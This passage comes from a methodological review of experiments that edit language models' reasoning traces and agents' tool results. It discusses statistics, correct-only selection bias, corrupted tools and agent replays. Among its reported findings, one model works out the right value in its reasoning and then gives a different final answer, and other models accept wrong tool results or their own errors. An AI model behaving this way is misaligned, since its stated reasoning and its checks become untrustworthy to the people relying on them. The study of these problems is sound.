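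The confidence interval has to reflect the number of questions as well as the number of runs. With 50 questions, 100 runs per question in each arm, and accuracy near 90%, treating all 5,000 runs in each arm as independent gives an interval of about ±1.2 points. But if the true effect varies between questions with a standard deviation of 20 points, the interval should be about ±5.7 points. Narrowing it would require more questions, because more runs on the same 50 would hardly help.

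Resampling whole questions gives an interval of the right width. The researcher draws 50 questions at random from the 50, allowing repeats, keeps all the runs for each one, and recalculates the average effect. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the averages form the interval. Ning and Huang and Zhang both resample this way. If a question contributes several edited steps, those steps should stay together too, since they share a trace.

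Questions on which the model's answers vary are the noisiest, but Huang and Zhang's results suggest that dropping them would discard the largest effects. A mildly worded opposing opinion moved models about 40 points more on questions where their own answers were divided than on questions where their answers always agreed. Reporting the two groups separately keeps that information.

Testing every step in a trace creates many chances for a false positive. In a trace of 144 sentences, the average length in Bogdan and colleagues' data, a 5% threshold would flag about seven sentences even if none had any effect. The Holm correction limits the chance of even one false positive, while the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which *ICE* uses, limits the expected share of false positives among the steps flagged as significant.

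Either correction can require far more control edits than researchers usually make. The randomisation test in *ICE* calculates

p = (1 + number of random edits that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random edits)

With 50 random edits per step, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02. For 144 steps, the Holm correction at 5% needs at least one p-value below 0.00035, which requires at least 2,879 random edits per step. Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% could work with 50, but only if at least 29 steps each show a larger effect than all of their random edits. Testing a few steps chosen in advance is usually more practical.

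The estimated effects of steps that pass the test will also tend to be exaggerated, because chance helped some of them pass. Researchers can avoid this by choosing steps with half of the runs and estimating their effects with the other half. Corrections for multiple tests don't remove this problem or account for choices made after looking at the data. Huang and Zhang acknowledge that they chose their nine main tests after a first analysis, so they repeated the central one with 80 new questions and reworded lines. The gap between two kinds of pushback, measured by how similarly the models ranked under each, fell from 0.86 to 0.65, though the new wording may explain part of that drop.

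## Tests run only on correctly answered problems

Many studies edit only traces that reached the right answer. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* used 600 competition maths problems that all nine of its models had solved, so that any later errors would come from the edits. Jia and Mu gave Gemma-2-9B 11,390 questions and edited only its solutions to the 7,691 it answered correctly.

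Testing only problems the model first answered correctly makes the results easier to interpret. If the correct answer is 163 and the model's answer changes from 153 to 157 after an edit, it is hard to say whether the edit did any damage. If the original answer was correct, any different answer is wrong. The edit may not have caused the error, though, because a model that solved a problem once may fail on an unedited rerun.

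Testing only correctly answered problems also changes which problems the result describes, and a step may matter more or less on the problems the model gets wrong. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, derive a formula for the difference and measure it in four models. They also review 18 papers and find that practice can vary within a single paper. Bogdan and colleagues, for instance, balanced correct and incorrect traces in their maths analysis but used only correct ones for MMLU.

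### Problems with a known answer after the edit

To compare correct-only results with results for all problems, researchers need to know the right response to an edit even when the model's first answer was wrong. Questions in ordinary language rarely allow this. Pan and Pan therefore generated arithmetic problems in which each line calculates a value from earlier ones. A program can change one value and recalculate everything that depends on it, including the correct answer.

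In this format, the running example would be "S1 = 48 + 76" followed by "S2 = S1 + 39", with the answer 163. The edit might replace the first line with "S1 = 130 (given)", which makes the correct answer 169. A model *complies* with the edit if it answers 169. A placebo edit preserves the meaning, for example by writing 76 + 48, so the answer should still be 163. The model receives each version in a separate request and solves it from the beginning at temperature zero.

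Pan and Pan used the placebo edits to validate the problem set but don't report how often each model passed them. Readers therefore can't tell from the compliance rates whether a model failed to respond to the edit or made an ordinary arithmetic mistake.

### The selection formula

The largest run used GLM-5.3 on 1,000 problems:

| GLM-5.3 | Complied with the edit | Did not comply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
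| Original answer correct | 299 | 216 | 515 |
| Original answer wrong | 208 | 277 | 485 |
| All problems | 507 | 493 | 1,000 |

Compliance is 50.7% on all problems and 58.1% (299 of 515) on those the model had answered correctly. The gap is 7.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.3 to 10.4.

To derive the formula, let A be 1 when the model complies and 0 otherwise, and let C be 1 when its original answer is correct and 0 otherwise. E stands for the average over all problems. The product AC is 1 only when both are 1, so compliance among correctly answered problems is E[AC]/E[C]. Subtracting compliance on all problems gives

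gap = E[AC]/E[C] − E[A] = (E[AC] − E[A]E[C]) / E[C] = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

The covariance is positive when compliance and correctness tend to occur together. Here it is 0.299 − 0.507 × 0.515 = 0.0379, and dividing by 0.515 gives a gap of 0.074. The formula holds regardless of why the two are related. The gap is zero if they are unrelated and negative if the model complies more often on problems it got wrong.

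The gap also equals the share of wrong answers multiplied by the difference in compliance between correctly and incorrectly answered problems. For GLM-5.3, this is again 0.485 × (58.1% − 42.9%) = 7.4 points. The restriction therefore can't change measured compliance much when it discards few problems. If a model is right 95% of the time, the gap can't exceed 5 points in either direction.

All four models had positive gaps, though two of the intervals include zero.

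| Model | Problems | Originally correct | Compliance, all problems | Compliance, correct only | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 1,000 | 51.5% | 50.7% | 58.1% | 7.4 (4.3 to 10.4) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 300 | 48.3% | 52.7% | 58.6% | 6.0 (0.2 to 11.8) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 200 | 66.5% | 55.5% | 57.9% | 2.4 (−2.6 to 7.2) |
| GLM-5.2 | 100 | 79.0% | 44.0% | 45.6% | 1.6 (−3.4 to 6.6) |

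DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranks first when all problems are included but third when only correctly answered ones are. The differences among the top three are too small to show a real change in order, but they show how easily the choice of problems could affect a ranking.

GLM-5.3 gave no readable answer in 72 cases, which Pan and Pan counted as failures to comply. Excluding unreadable answers lowers GLM-5.3's gap from 7.36 to 7.14 points and the other models' gaps by 0.1 to 0.8 points. GLM-5.3's gap stays positive under either extreme assumption about the missing answers. If the model would have complied in all 41 cases where the original answer was wrong and in none of the other 31, the gap would be 3.3 points. Under the opposite assumption, it would be 10.3 points.

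### Difficulty and shortcuts

Differences in difficulty can create a gap between compliance on correctly answered problems and compliance on all problems. Suppose a model answers 90% of easy problems correctly and complies with 80% of edits to them. For hard problems, it answers 30% correctly and complies with 40% of edits. Suppose also that correctness and compliance are unrelated within each group. With equal numbers of easy and hard problems, overall compliance is 60%, but compliance among correctly answered problems is 70%, because most of those are easy.

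Pan and Pan used the number of editable operations as a rough measure of difficulty. GLM-5.3's accuracy fell from 75% on problems with one editable operation to 30% on those with eleven. Differences between these groups account for 42.8% of its gap, or about 3.1 of the 7.4 points. The rest arises among problems with the same number of editable operations, but it could still reflect difficulty, since those problems aren't all equally hard. The share also depends on the measure. It was only 26.6% when Pan and Pan grouped problems by how far the edit moved the correct answer.

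Testing only correctly answered problems can also bias estimates of how much a model relies on its trace, because the model may reach the right answer through a shortcut, such as copying a hint or remembering the problem. Suppose a model uses its trace on half the problems and a shortcut on the other half, and edits to the trace affect the answer only when the model uses it. If the model is right 90% of the time with the trace and 60% with the shortcut, 60% of its correct answers come from the trace, so a correct-only test overstates its actual reliance of 50%. If the two accuracies are swapped, only 40% of correct answers come from the trace, and the test understates reliance. This is an example of *collider bias*, which can arise when researchers select cases by an outcome that has more than one cause.

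Garcia's question-only control can detect shortcuts where the model answers from the question alone. Pan and Pan looked for another shortcut, copying, by including a stated value in the problems. This value matched the original answer about 72% of the time and stayed the same after the edit, so a model that copied it could get the original problem right but would fail the edited one. They detected no copying in the main runs, but their method would miss a model that copied a correct value without mentioning it, so shortcuts may still have contributed to the gap.

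In a small follow-up, Pan and Pan told DeepSeek-V4-Pro to rely on a stated value that was wrong, and it gave that value in all 12 tests. They report that in one case the model worked out the right number in its trace and then replaced it in the final answer. A faithfulness test should detect this kind of mismatch, but an analysis of only correct answers would have discarded all 12 cases.

### Edits to the problem and edits to the trace

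Pan and Pan edited the problem's graph of values, not a sentence in the model's own trace. Complying with the edit therefore means solving a slightly different problem, which a model that solved the original was unsurprisingly more likely to do. The edit can also make the problem easier by supplying a value the model would otherwise have to calculate. On problems with one editable operation, GLM-5.3 solved 75% of the originals and 92% of the edited versions.

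So the 7.4 points aren't an estimate of the bias in tests that edit traces. The formula still applies to those tests whenever researchers can score the response to the edit on every problem, but the covariance could be larger, smaller or negative.

Jia and Mu's results suggest that testing only correctly answered problems could understate how much models depend on their traces. On MMLU, where the question format and kinds of edits were the same across subjects, a corrupted step led to a wrong answer 7.5% of the time in high-school psychology and 53.7% of the time in global facts, a harder subject. If models depend more on their traces when problems are hard, keeping only correct answers over-represents the problems where the trace matters least.

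Jia and Mu argue that their comparisons between tasks hold because testing only correctly answered problems biases every difficulty level in the same direction. That isn't quite enough, since the amount of bias can differ. They discarded 13.5% of GSM8K questions but 42.1% of BIG-Bench Hard questions, so the bias could be much larger in the harder set.

### Missed errors and correct drafts

Researchers studying verification can select traces by the final answer or by the *draft*, the result the model reached before checking. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* has data on both. The researchers replayed each agent's actions up to its first complete draft, scored that draft with the benchmark's official tests, and compared the score with the result of the agent's own check.

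On average, 31.9% of drafts were correct. The checks detected 61.4% of the wrong drafts and passed 90.3% of the correct ones, and the agents repaired 49.4% of the errors they detected. The table applies these averages to 1,000 drafts. It assumes that correct drafts stay correct and that agents never fix an error the check missed.

| Draft and what followed | Number | Kept if the final answer must be correct | Kept if the draft must be correct |
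|---|---|---|---|
| Correct draft | 319 | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong draft, error detected and repaired | 206 | Yes | No |
| Wrong draft, error detected but not repaired | 212 | No | No |
| Wrong draft, error not detected | 263 | No | No |

If researchers keep only problems with correct final answers, every wrong draft left in the sample is one that the check caught, so the detection rate appears to be 100% instead of 61.4%. Real agents sometimes fix an error later that the check missed, so the measured rate would be somewhat lower, but still far too high.

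If a study keeps only problems with correct drafts, the check has no errors to catch. Deleting the check then can't show any benefit from catching errors, and may even appear to help by preventing false alarms. The same checks can therefore look useless in this sample and perfect in another.

Testing only on correct drafts also can't distinguish a careful check from one that approves everything. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had six models answer questions about medical images and then judge their own answers in a new request. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers.

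Jin and colleagues also found that the models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models. The odds were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high, after adjusting for how lenient each model was and how convincing each model's errors were. The models checked the answers in separate requests, so checks within a trace may behave differently. Even so, a test of verification should preferably use wrong drafts from the model under test, because errors from another model could make its checks look better than they are.

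### When a restricted sample is right

A restricted sample is suitable when the question is about that group and the selection depends only on what happened before the step under test. Zhou and colleagues met both conditions when they measured how often further reasoning loses a correct answer. They selected 379 points in the traces where the current answer was correct, without looking at how the traces ended. Using only traces with correct final answers would have excluded the 12 points whose original traces ended with a wrong answer, and reduced the measured loss of accuracy from 3.6 to 2.0 percentage points.

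Tests of error correction need the opposite restriction, to traces that contain errors. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* discards traces without errors because they contain nothing to correct. For the check in the 48 + 76 + 39 trace, the equivalent would be to test drafts whose first calculation gave 153 or another wrong number. Measuring false alarms still requires correct drafts.

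Wrong drafts may be scarce, so researchers can deliberately collect equal numbers of right and wrong ones, then weight the results by how common each kind is in ordinary use:

overall effect = P(draft right) × effect on right drafts + P(draft wrong) × effect on wrong drafts

Suppose 5% of drafts are wrong, and deleting the check lowers accuracy by 40 points on those drafts but has no effect on the rest. The overall drop is then 2 points. Both numbers are worth reporting, since the first measures how much the check helps when there is an error to catch and the second how much it adds in ordinary use.

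When researchers can score an edit only if the original answer was correct, they should report how many traces they discarded and the range of results those traces could have produced. For GLM-5.3, the 58.1% compliance on correctly answered problems would by itself be compatible with anything from 29.9% to 78.4% on the full set.

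## Corrupted tool results and removed tool calls

An agent's trace contains text that the model didn't write. Suppose the model works out that 48 + 76 + 39 is 163, then writes "print(39 + 76 + 48)" to check the sum. The result comes from the interpreter that runs the code.

This changes what makes an edit look natural. A search result about an obscure subject can be very improbable under the model and still be ordinary, so foreign text in this position need not be off-policy. It is more useful to check whether the tool could have returned the edited result after that call. An interpreter often prints numbers like 173, but that code can't produce 173. A researcher who wants to edit the check has several options, and most leave a contradiction in the trace.

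| Edit | What the agent reads | What doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| Change the result | Its own call, then 173 | The result contradicts the code |
| Change the call and the result | "print(39 + 76 + 58)", then 173 | The code contradicts the question, and the model didn't write it |
| Replace the result with an error message | Its own call, then a failure | Nothing, but the agent will probably try again |
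| Remove the call and its result | The first calculation only | Any later text that mentions the check |

### Fourteen models with unreliable tools

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, measured how often 14 models, acting as agents, pass on wrong results from three tools. The first was web search. For 418 factual questions, a language model rewrote the search results to support a chosen wrong answer, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one. The second was a sub-agent, another language model that summarises documents on request. The researchers replaced one main claim in each summary with a false one. The third ran code for 300 arithmetic problems. The researchers multiplied or divided every number in its output by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed the sign in half of the problems.

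The *adoption rate* is how often the planted content ended up in the final answer. The *override rate* is the adoption rate on only the items the model answered correctly in at least two of three runs without the tool.

| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

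The override rate is better evidence of misplaced trust than the adoption rate, because an agent that doesn't know an answer has good reason to believe a search engine. Some of the planted answers had also once been true, so a model with outdated knowledge might have given them anyway. This may help explain why adoption rose from 59.7% for facts that never change to 76.6% for facts that change quickly, while the override rate stayed between 54% and 56%.

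Newer and larger models had the same problem. On a subset of 90 search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted the wrong answer about half the time and abandoned their own correct answer 33% to 40% of the time.

Agents adopted 56.3% of wrong arithmetic results that kept the correct sign but only 14.7% of those with the sign reversed. They adopted 57.1% of wrong logarithms but only 13.0% of wrong sums, probably because they could tell without a tool that a sum was wrong. A low adoption rate therefore doesn't show that an agent ignores its tool, since it may have read the result and rejected it.

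Models often adopted a wrong result even after noticing a problem. In two Qwen models that expose their full reasoning, 88% and 96% of the runs that adopted a wrong arithmetic result mentioned a conflict, and 73% and 64% stated the correct value. Nearly every model also called the code executor more often when its results were wrong. But the researchers multiplied every result for a given problem by the same factor, so running the code again gave the same wrong number, which may have made the error more convincing. A different calculation could have exposed the error. For example, changing 163 to 173 means multiplying by about 1.061, so an agent that tested the tool with 100 + 100 would have got 212.3.

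Six models adopted a wrong number in 40.2% of runs when it came from the code executor, but in 1.8% when the user's message stated it. The models had no tool in the second condition and probably did the arithmetic themselves. A researcher who pastes an edited result into a prompt, instead of returning it through the tool, may therefore be measuring something quite different from the influence of a tool result.

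### What a confirming result contributes

It's tempting to read a high adoption rate as proof that the agent relies on its checks. But corruption tests how the agent reacts to a result that disagrees with it, and most checks agree. For the running example, these are two separate effects:

effect of a wrong result = Pr(163 | result is 163) − Pr(163 | result is 173)

effect of an ordinary check = Pr(163 | result is 163) − Pr(163 | no check)

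Corrupting a tool result can have a large effect even when removing the tool call has almost none. GPT-5.4-nano, for example, solved 93.6% of the arithmetic problems without a tool, so correct results could raise its accuracy by at most 6.4 points. When given wrong results, it adopted the planted number 60.4% of the time. So a tool result can determine the model's answer, but a correct result may have made no difference on most of these problems.

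The experiment also didn't test verification itself. Yang and colleagues told the agents to use the code executor, and the agents typically needed it to get an answer, not to check one they had already written. An agent that has just written its own answer, such as "the total is 163", might defer to the tool less.

### One wrong argument

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, altered the agent's call and left the tool's result unedited. The tools simulated a calendar, a weather service, medical records and a shop. After the agent wrote its first call, but before the tool ran it, software replaced one argument with a wrong but valid one, such as Manchester instead of London. The agent then received real output for the altered call and could detect the change only from that output.

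In the control condition, the same model did the same task with no replacement. Across 1,085 such pairs from seven mostly older models, the error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5%, an estimated effect of 22.0 points (95% confidence interval 18.4 to 25.5).

A program scored each run by checking its calls and the values in its answer. It counted a run as wrong if the agent never made the call with the correct argument, whatever the answer said. This rule could account for part of the effect, but that part seems small. In 286 pairs, the run with the replacement was wrong and the control was right. The agent never made the correct call in 157 of these, but in 135 of the 157 the answer also contained values that the correct results didn't support.

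A model that makes no tool calls will look robust in a test like this. Gemini-2.0-Flash ran no tool in 165 of its 175 runs with the replacement, often because it wrote a call and a final answer together and the software accepted the answer without running the call. Its error rate rose by only 0.6 points, from 94.9%. The effect across all models was 44.7 points in runs where the altered call ran and no call failed. Selecting those runs depends on what the agent did after the replacement, which can bias the figure, and Gurram treats it as descriptive.

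A second control used the 351 pairs in which neither run executed a tool, so the replacement couldn't have affected the answer. The scoring program marked all of these runs wrong, so the control can't test the program, but it can test language models used as judges. Scores from a panel of three judges differed by −2.8 points, with an interval that includes zero, so the panel showed no clear false effect. But it missed most of the real effect across all the pairs, where its scores rose by only 2.5 points. Scores from a simple text-matching rule fell by 3.2 points. Both methods compared answers with reference texts such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", which can't be used to check whether the temperature is right.

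Each arm ran each task only once. In another part of the study, two identical runs of GPT-4o-mini at temperature zero disagreed on about 15% of the labels. Chance may therefore explain many of the 47 pairs in which only the control was wrong, and a similar number in which only the other arm was wrong.

### Agents run without their tools

Removing the tool tests more directly whether an agent needed it. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this with Thyme and DeepEyesV2, two agents that answer questions about images. Both write code to crop or enlarge an image or to do calculations. In one example, an agent asked what a glove is made of writes code that only reloads and displays the original image before it answers, while a model with no tools gets the question right on its first try.

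The tool-free run used the same agent with a prompt that forbade code. The researchers then compared the two runs on questions where the agent had originally called a tool.

| Agent | Both runs right | Both wrong | Only the tool run right | Only the tool-free run right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyesV2 | 52.3% | 29.0% | 9.3% | 9.4% |
| Thyme | 71.3% | 20.3% | 4.5% | 4.0% |

The tool-free run was right on 61.7% of the questions for DeepEyesV2 and 75.3% for Thyme (the sum of the first and last columns). So most calls were on questions the agent could answer without tools. The tools also appear to have spoiled about as many answers as they corrected. Two random runs of an agent would produce the same balance even if tools had no effect, so some of these differences may be noise.

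Thyme's results on mathematical reasoning are one clear exception that the averages obscure. Thyme made calls on 123 of the questions in this category. Only the tool run was right on 22.0% of them (about 27), and only the tool-free run was right on 3.3% (about 4), a difference that is hard to attribute to chance.

Guo and colleagues call their tool-free run out-of-distribution because they trained neither agent to work under that prompt. If the unfamiliar prompt lowered accuracy, the tools would look more useful than they are, so it can't explain why they look so dispensable. Longer written reasoning is also an unlikely explanation, because the tool-free runs were slightly shorter. But the comparison measures the value of having tools throughout a run, not the effect of deleting one call from an existing trace.

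Guo and colleagues also edited existing traces in two ways. One edit replaced each call's result with an empty placeholder, and the other removed the call but kept the result. On a chart-reading benchmark, DeepEyesV2 scored 88.1% with the full trace, 87.1% without the results and 80.2% without the calls. They infer that the form of a tool call drives much of this agent's behaviour. That may be true, but removing the calls may also remove useful reasoning in the code, and a result with no call before it is an unusual input for an agent. Both edits left Thyme's accuracy on this benchmark almost unchanged.

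### The result and the thinking around it

Removing a tool call can also remove some reasoning. An agent that calls a tool has to formulate the problem as code, and it usually reasons further once the result arrives. Either step could improve the answer even if the result contributed nothing.

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TACO*, ran into this problem when designing a training method that rewards useful calls. They force an answer just before the call and another after the agent has read the result and reasoned about it. The value of the call is

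value = score(answer after) − score(answer before)

where a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and a missing one 0. In an appendix, they state that the difference combines the tool's output with the reasoning it triggers, because that reasoning exists only on one side. They argue that this combined effect is what the agent controls when it decides whether to make a call. That's reasonable for training, but it doesn't show what the result contributed.

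They also treat the first answer as the one the agent would give without the tool. A forced answer can't establish that, because an agent without a tool could have kept reasoning. Zhou and colleagues found with inserted corrections that forced and finished answers can differ greatly. Some of the credit given to the tool may therefore belong to reasoning the agent could have done without it.

A third arm would separate the two. The agent makes its call, receives a result with no useful content, and keeps reasoning. With invented figures:

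| Condition | Correct |
|---|---|
| Forced to answer before the call | 60% |
| Call returns nothing useful, agent continues | 75% |
| Call returns the real result, agent continues | 90% |

The total gain is 30 points, but only the last 15 come from what the tool returned.

In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) tested the same distinction on a task that needs a lot of exact calculation. The model has to reconstruct a hidden logical formula from examples, one term at a time. To find each new term, it must first cancel out the effect of all the terms it already has. With 127 known terms, Claude Opus 4.8 found the next one in 3 of 100 attempts without tools and in 49 of 50 with code.

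To find out whether running the code was responsible, Koplow and colleagues let two small Qwen models run code to solve one step. They then turned execution off and set the next step with new examples, keeping the whole conversation, including the working program and its output. The models could revise their answer up to three times. They were right in 0.2% and 0.4% of first attempts, no better than guessing, and revision didn't help. Having a working program and chances to revise was no substitute for running the code. The researchers designed the task to need long exact calculations, though, so the result is weak evidence about checks that a model can do without running code, such as adding three numbers.

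### Feedback without the facts

A placebo can separate the effect of a tool result's content from the effect of its form. İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, used one to study whether small code models can repair programs that fail their tests. The study covered 290 pairs of a model and a programming task, and in each pair the model had failed the task in all eight earlier attempts. Each model then had four more attempts under several conditions. In one, it saw its failed code and facts from running the tests. In the placebo condition, it saw failed code and the same number of generic bullet points instead of the facts.

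| What the model saw before trying again | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Nothing from the earlier attempt | 26 |
| Failed code | 8 |
| Failed code and generic bullets | 11 |
| Failed code and test facts | 26 |

Twenty-two cases were solved with the facts but not the bullets, and 7 with the bullets but not the facts. Comparing the facts only with no feedback would have hidden this difference, because both solved 26. The two probably tied because showing a model its failed code made it do worse, and the facts made up for that.

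The evidence that the facts themselves mattered is fairly weak. The placebo matched the number of bullets but not their exact length or vocabulary, and the result was reversed in a small separate sample. In later tests on harder cases, details of how the program ran did no better than a placebo. All the models had between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The feedback reported failures, so the study can't show what a model gains from learning that its program passed.

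### Controls for an edited result

A tool-free run shows whether the agent could have reached the answer anyway. To study a single tool call that checks an earlier calculation, the researcher should start this run just before the call, keep the calculation in place, and set no limit on the length of the agent's reasoning. A tool-free run from the start would also measure the tool's effect on earlier steps.

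Replaying the call with its original result using the same software that makes the edits shows how often answers change when the content stays the same. If the tool alters files or records, the researcher has to restore the environment first.

The experiment also needs a result that looks just as normal but doesn't bear on the answer. For a search engine, this could be a page of similar length about another subject. It's harder for a calculator, because an unrelated number after "print(39 + 76 + 48)" is a wrong answer, and empty output also contradicts the code. The experimenter could replace the whole call with another valid one, such as code that prints the date, but this also changes text that the model wrote.

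Finally, the researcher needs a rule for handling further calls, since agents often call again when a result looks wrong. Gurram altered only the first call, which tests whether an agent recovers from a single fault by repeating the call. Yang and colleagues altered every call, which tests what an agent does when its tool is consistently wrong. Blocking further calls would keep later checks from hiding the effect of the altered result, but it would also reveal to the agent that something had changed.

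Any rule for corrupting tool results has to cover equivalent calls written in a different form. For search, Yang and colleagues fixed one wrong answer per question and edited the results of whatever queries the agent wrote. For arithmetic, multiplying each result by a fixed factor can give different final answers depending on how the agent splits the calculation. If the agent splits the check into two calls, 39 + 76 returns 122.1, and adding 48 to that returns about 180.5 instead of the 173 that a single call would return. Scoring only for 173 would miss this error, so Yang and colleagues counted any altered number returned during the run.

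Researchers should report the number of calls in each arm and how often the edited result reached the agent. Claude Sonnet 5 received the planted answer on 60% of the search questions and Grok 4.6 on all of them, so their adoption rates (59.3% and 48.9%) cover different sets of questions.

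## Replaying an agent's run from one step

An agent's tool calls can change files, databases and web pages, so the researcher has to restore the environment to its state just before the edited step, as well as give the model the edited trace. Otherwise, a file that the agent deleted at step 30 will already be missing when it restarts from step 20. After restoring the environment, the researcher changes one action and lets the same agent continue on its own.

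### Restoring the state

One way to restore the state is to rerun the recorded actions in a clean copy of the environment. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) does this in a simulated back office of an online retailer, where agents look up orders, read policies and issue refunds. All the tools are deterministic. Before applying an edit, the software checks that each repeated action returns its recorded output, byte for byte.

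Real software can come close to this. *The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) repeated 11,702 recorded commands from programming tasks in fresh containers (isolated copies of a computer's software). The return code matched in 99.99% of cases. A return code shows only whether a command succeeded or how it failed, so matching it is a weaker check than comparing the whole output.

Another way to return to a chosen step is to restart the agent and feed it recorded results. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) log every model response and tool result, then return them in order until the agent reaches that step. If the agent makes a request that differs from the log, the replay stops. This avoids running the tools again, but it also doesn't repeat their effects on the environment. The agent may then continue from a history in which it saved a file, even though the file doesn't exist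 in the restarted environment.

A third option is to save a snapshot of the whole environment. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a useful test for a snapshot, which is that any fixed sequence of actions should have the same distribution of results from the restored state as from the original.

An agent may act differently on replay even when its earlier steps are restored exactly. When Luan and colleagues restored the steps before a failure this way, the same failure reappeared in 80.8% of replays, compared with 68.0% when they reran the whole task. If a researcher had also changed an action, some of the remaining replays would look as if the change had fixed the failure.

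### Replaying the original action as a placebo

Canale and Soulis built their benchmark to measure how well models diagnose failed runs. A diagnosing model reads the whole run and proposes one replacement action at one step. The software restores the state before that step and executes the replacement, and the original agent continues five times. In the placebo arm, the agent's own action goes through the same procedure, also with five continuations. The score is

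causal repair = (1/5) Σ Y(t, a′) − (1/5) Σ Y(t, aₜ)

where t is the step, aₜ the original action and a′ the replacement. Y is 1 if a continuation completes the task and 0 if it fails.

One 44-step run shows why the second term matters. The agent failed because its email to a customer was missing or incomplete. Seven diagnosing models replaced the email at step 43, and all five continuations from each replacement succeeded. With the original email, one of five succeeded, so these models scored +80 points. Another model changed the refund at step 42, and none of its continuations succeeded. With the original refund, three of five succeeded, so that model scored −60 points. Replaying from step 42 gave the agent a chance to write a better email at step 43. Without a placebo, a researcher could have credited a useless edit at step 42 with those three successes.

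The placebo's success rate depends heavily on the step. When Canale and Soulis replayed original actions, 27.7% of continuations succeeded at random steps, compared with 2% at the steps that diagnosing models chose in the third quarter of a run.

Without a restriction, the replacement could also carry advice. For example, a model could write a full plan in the "reason" field of a refund, and the agent might follow it. To prevent this, the software discards that kind of text and shortens other free text.

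The placebo doesn't control for who wrote the action, because the agent wrote the original but another model wrote the replacement. The difference in authorship probably matters less for a structured tool call than for a sentence of reasoning, but the benchmark doesn't test this.

### Choosing runs that fail reliably

A failed run is a poor test of a repair if the agent usually succeeds on a second try. Canale and Soulis therefore considered only failures on tasks that the agent failed in at least two of three fresh attempts. These 78 failures and 65 successful runs made up 143 candidates. At each candidate's first irreversible step, such as a refund, they replayed the original action five times. They kept failures whose replays succeeded at most once and successes whose replays succeeded at least four times.

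The filter left 103 runs, 62 of them failures. When replayed, these failures succeeded 3.5% of the time on average. That average is probably too low, because the same five replays determined which runs were kept. An agent with a real 40% chance of success would pass the filter about a third of the time. The fresh placebo at each diagnosed step corrects for this.

A trial with a stronger agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash, shows that an uncalibrated failure can mislead. In 210 attempts, only three failures met the two-out-of-three rule. For those three, replaying the agent's own actions led to success 60%, 80% and 80% of the time.

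### Thirteen models and too few tasks

Of the 13 diagnosing models, Grok 4.7 scored highest, at +51.3 points (95% confidence interval 40 to 63), and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored lowest, at +32.3 (22 to 43). A single well-chosen action can therefore rescue many of these runs. None of the 78 pairwise differences between models was significant after the Holm correction, so the experiment doesn't establish which model diagnoses best.

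The main limit was the number of tasks. Between two of the top six models, the difference in score varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 33 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points at the 5% level, a paired comparison needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 33² / 10² ≈ 85 tasks

which is close to the 84 that Canale and Soulis report. They had 62. A difference of 5 points would need about 337. These figures are for a single comparison. With the Holm correction for 78 comparisons, detecting a 10-point difference could take nearly 200 tasks.

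Adding more continuations per task would have helped much less than adding more tasks. Using one continuation instead of five changed a model's score by only 3.2 points on average. A study can also have enough tasks to show that each of two steps matters but too few to show which matters more.

### Replays without a placebo

*Project Ariadne* reversed the logic of an agent's first reasoning step and let the agent continue from there. A second model rated how similar the new answer was to the original, from 0 to 1. The faithfulness score is 1 minus this similarity, and an answer that stays nearly the same counts as a violation. Of the 30 audited traces, 76.7% were violations, with a rate of 96% for science questions and 20% for mathematics.

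No arm had the agent continue from its original first step, so the average faithfulness score of 0.329 in mathematics may include ordinary variation between runs. If two unedited continuations had an average similarity of 0.75, variation alone would produce a score of 0.25.

The agent's own corrections might explain why the science answers stayed the same, but random variation can't. The paper reports that the agent often noticed the contradiction and returned to its usual view. In one case, it had to start from a denial of human-caused climate change and still reached almost its original answer. The unchanged answers therefore don't prove that the reasoning was "Reasoning Theater".

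For failed runs, a missing placebo usually makes edits look more effective than they are. A run selected because it failed always has a recorded score of zero. If an agent succeeds 60% of the time from some step, an edit that does nothing will therefore appear to repair 60% of its failures. *CausalFlow* (2026) changes steps in failed runs and reports that many then succeed, but according to Canale and Soulis it has no paired placebo, so some of those successes may be luck.

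The training method in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* also skips the placebo and compares the recorded run with one alternative continuation. This comparison is fair on average if the researcher chooses the step in advance and doesn't select runs by outcome, because the recorded run is a random draw.

Successful runs are also unstable. Luan and colleagues reran 54 of them three times each from the start, and 85 of the 162 reruns failed. Their repair method, which detects a suspicious step and gives the agent advice at that step, fixed 20.2% of failures, compared with 3.7% for an intervention at a random step. The random intervention didn't include that advice, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the choice of step from the effect of the advice, as they acknowledge.

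### Redrawing a step

Researchers can also use a replay to estimate how much a step mattered without writing a replacement for it. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) defines five operations on a step. The table applies them to an agent that has calculated 48 + 76 + 39 and is about to check the sum with code.

| Operation | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Resample | The agent writes the action again | It may check differently or not at all |
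| Force an action | The researcher chooses the action | The agent adds only 48 and 76 |
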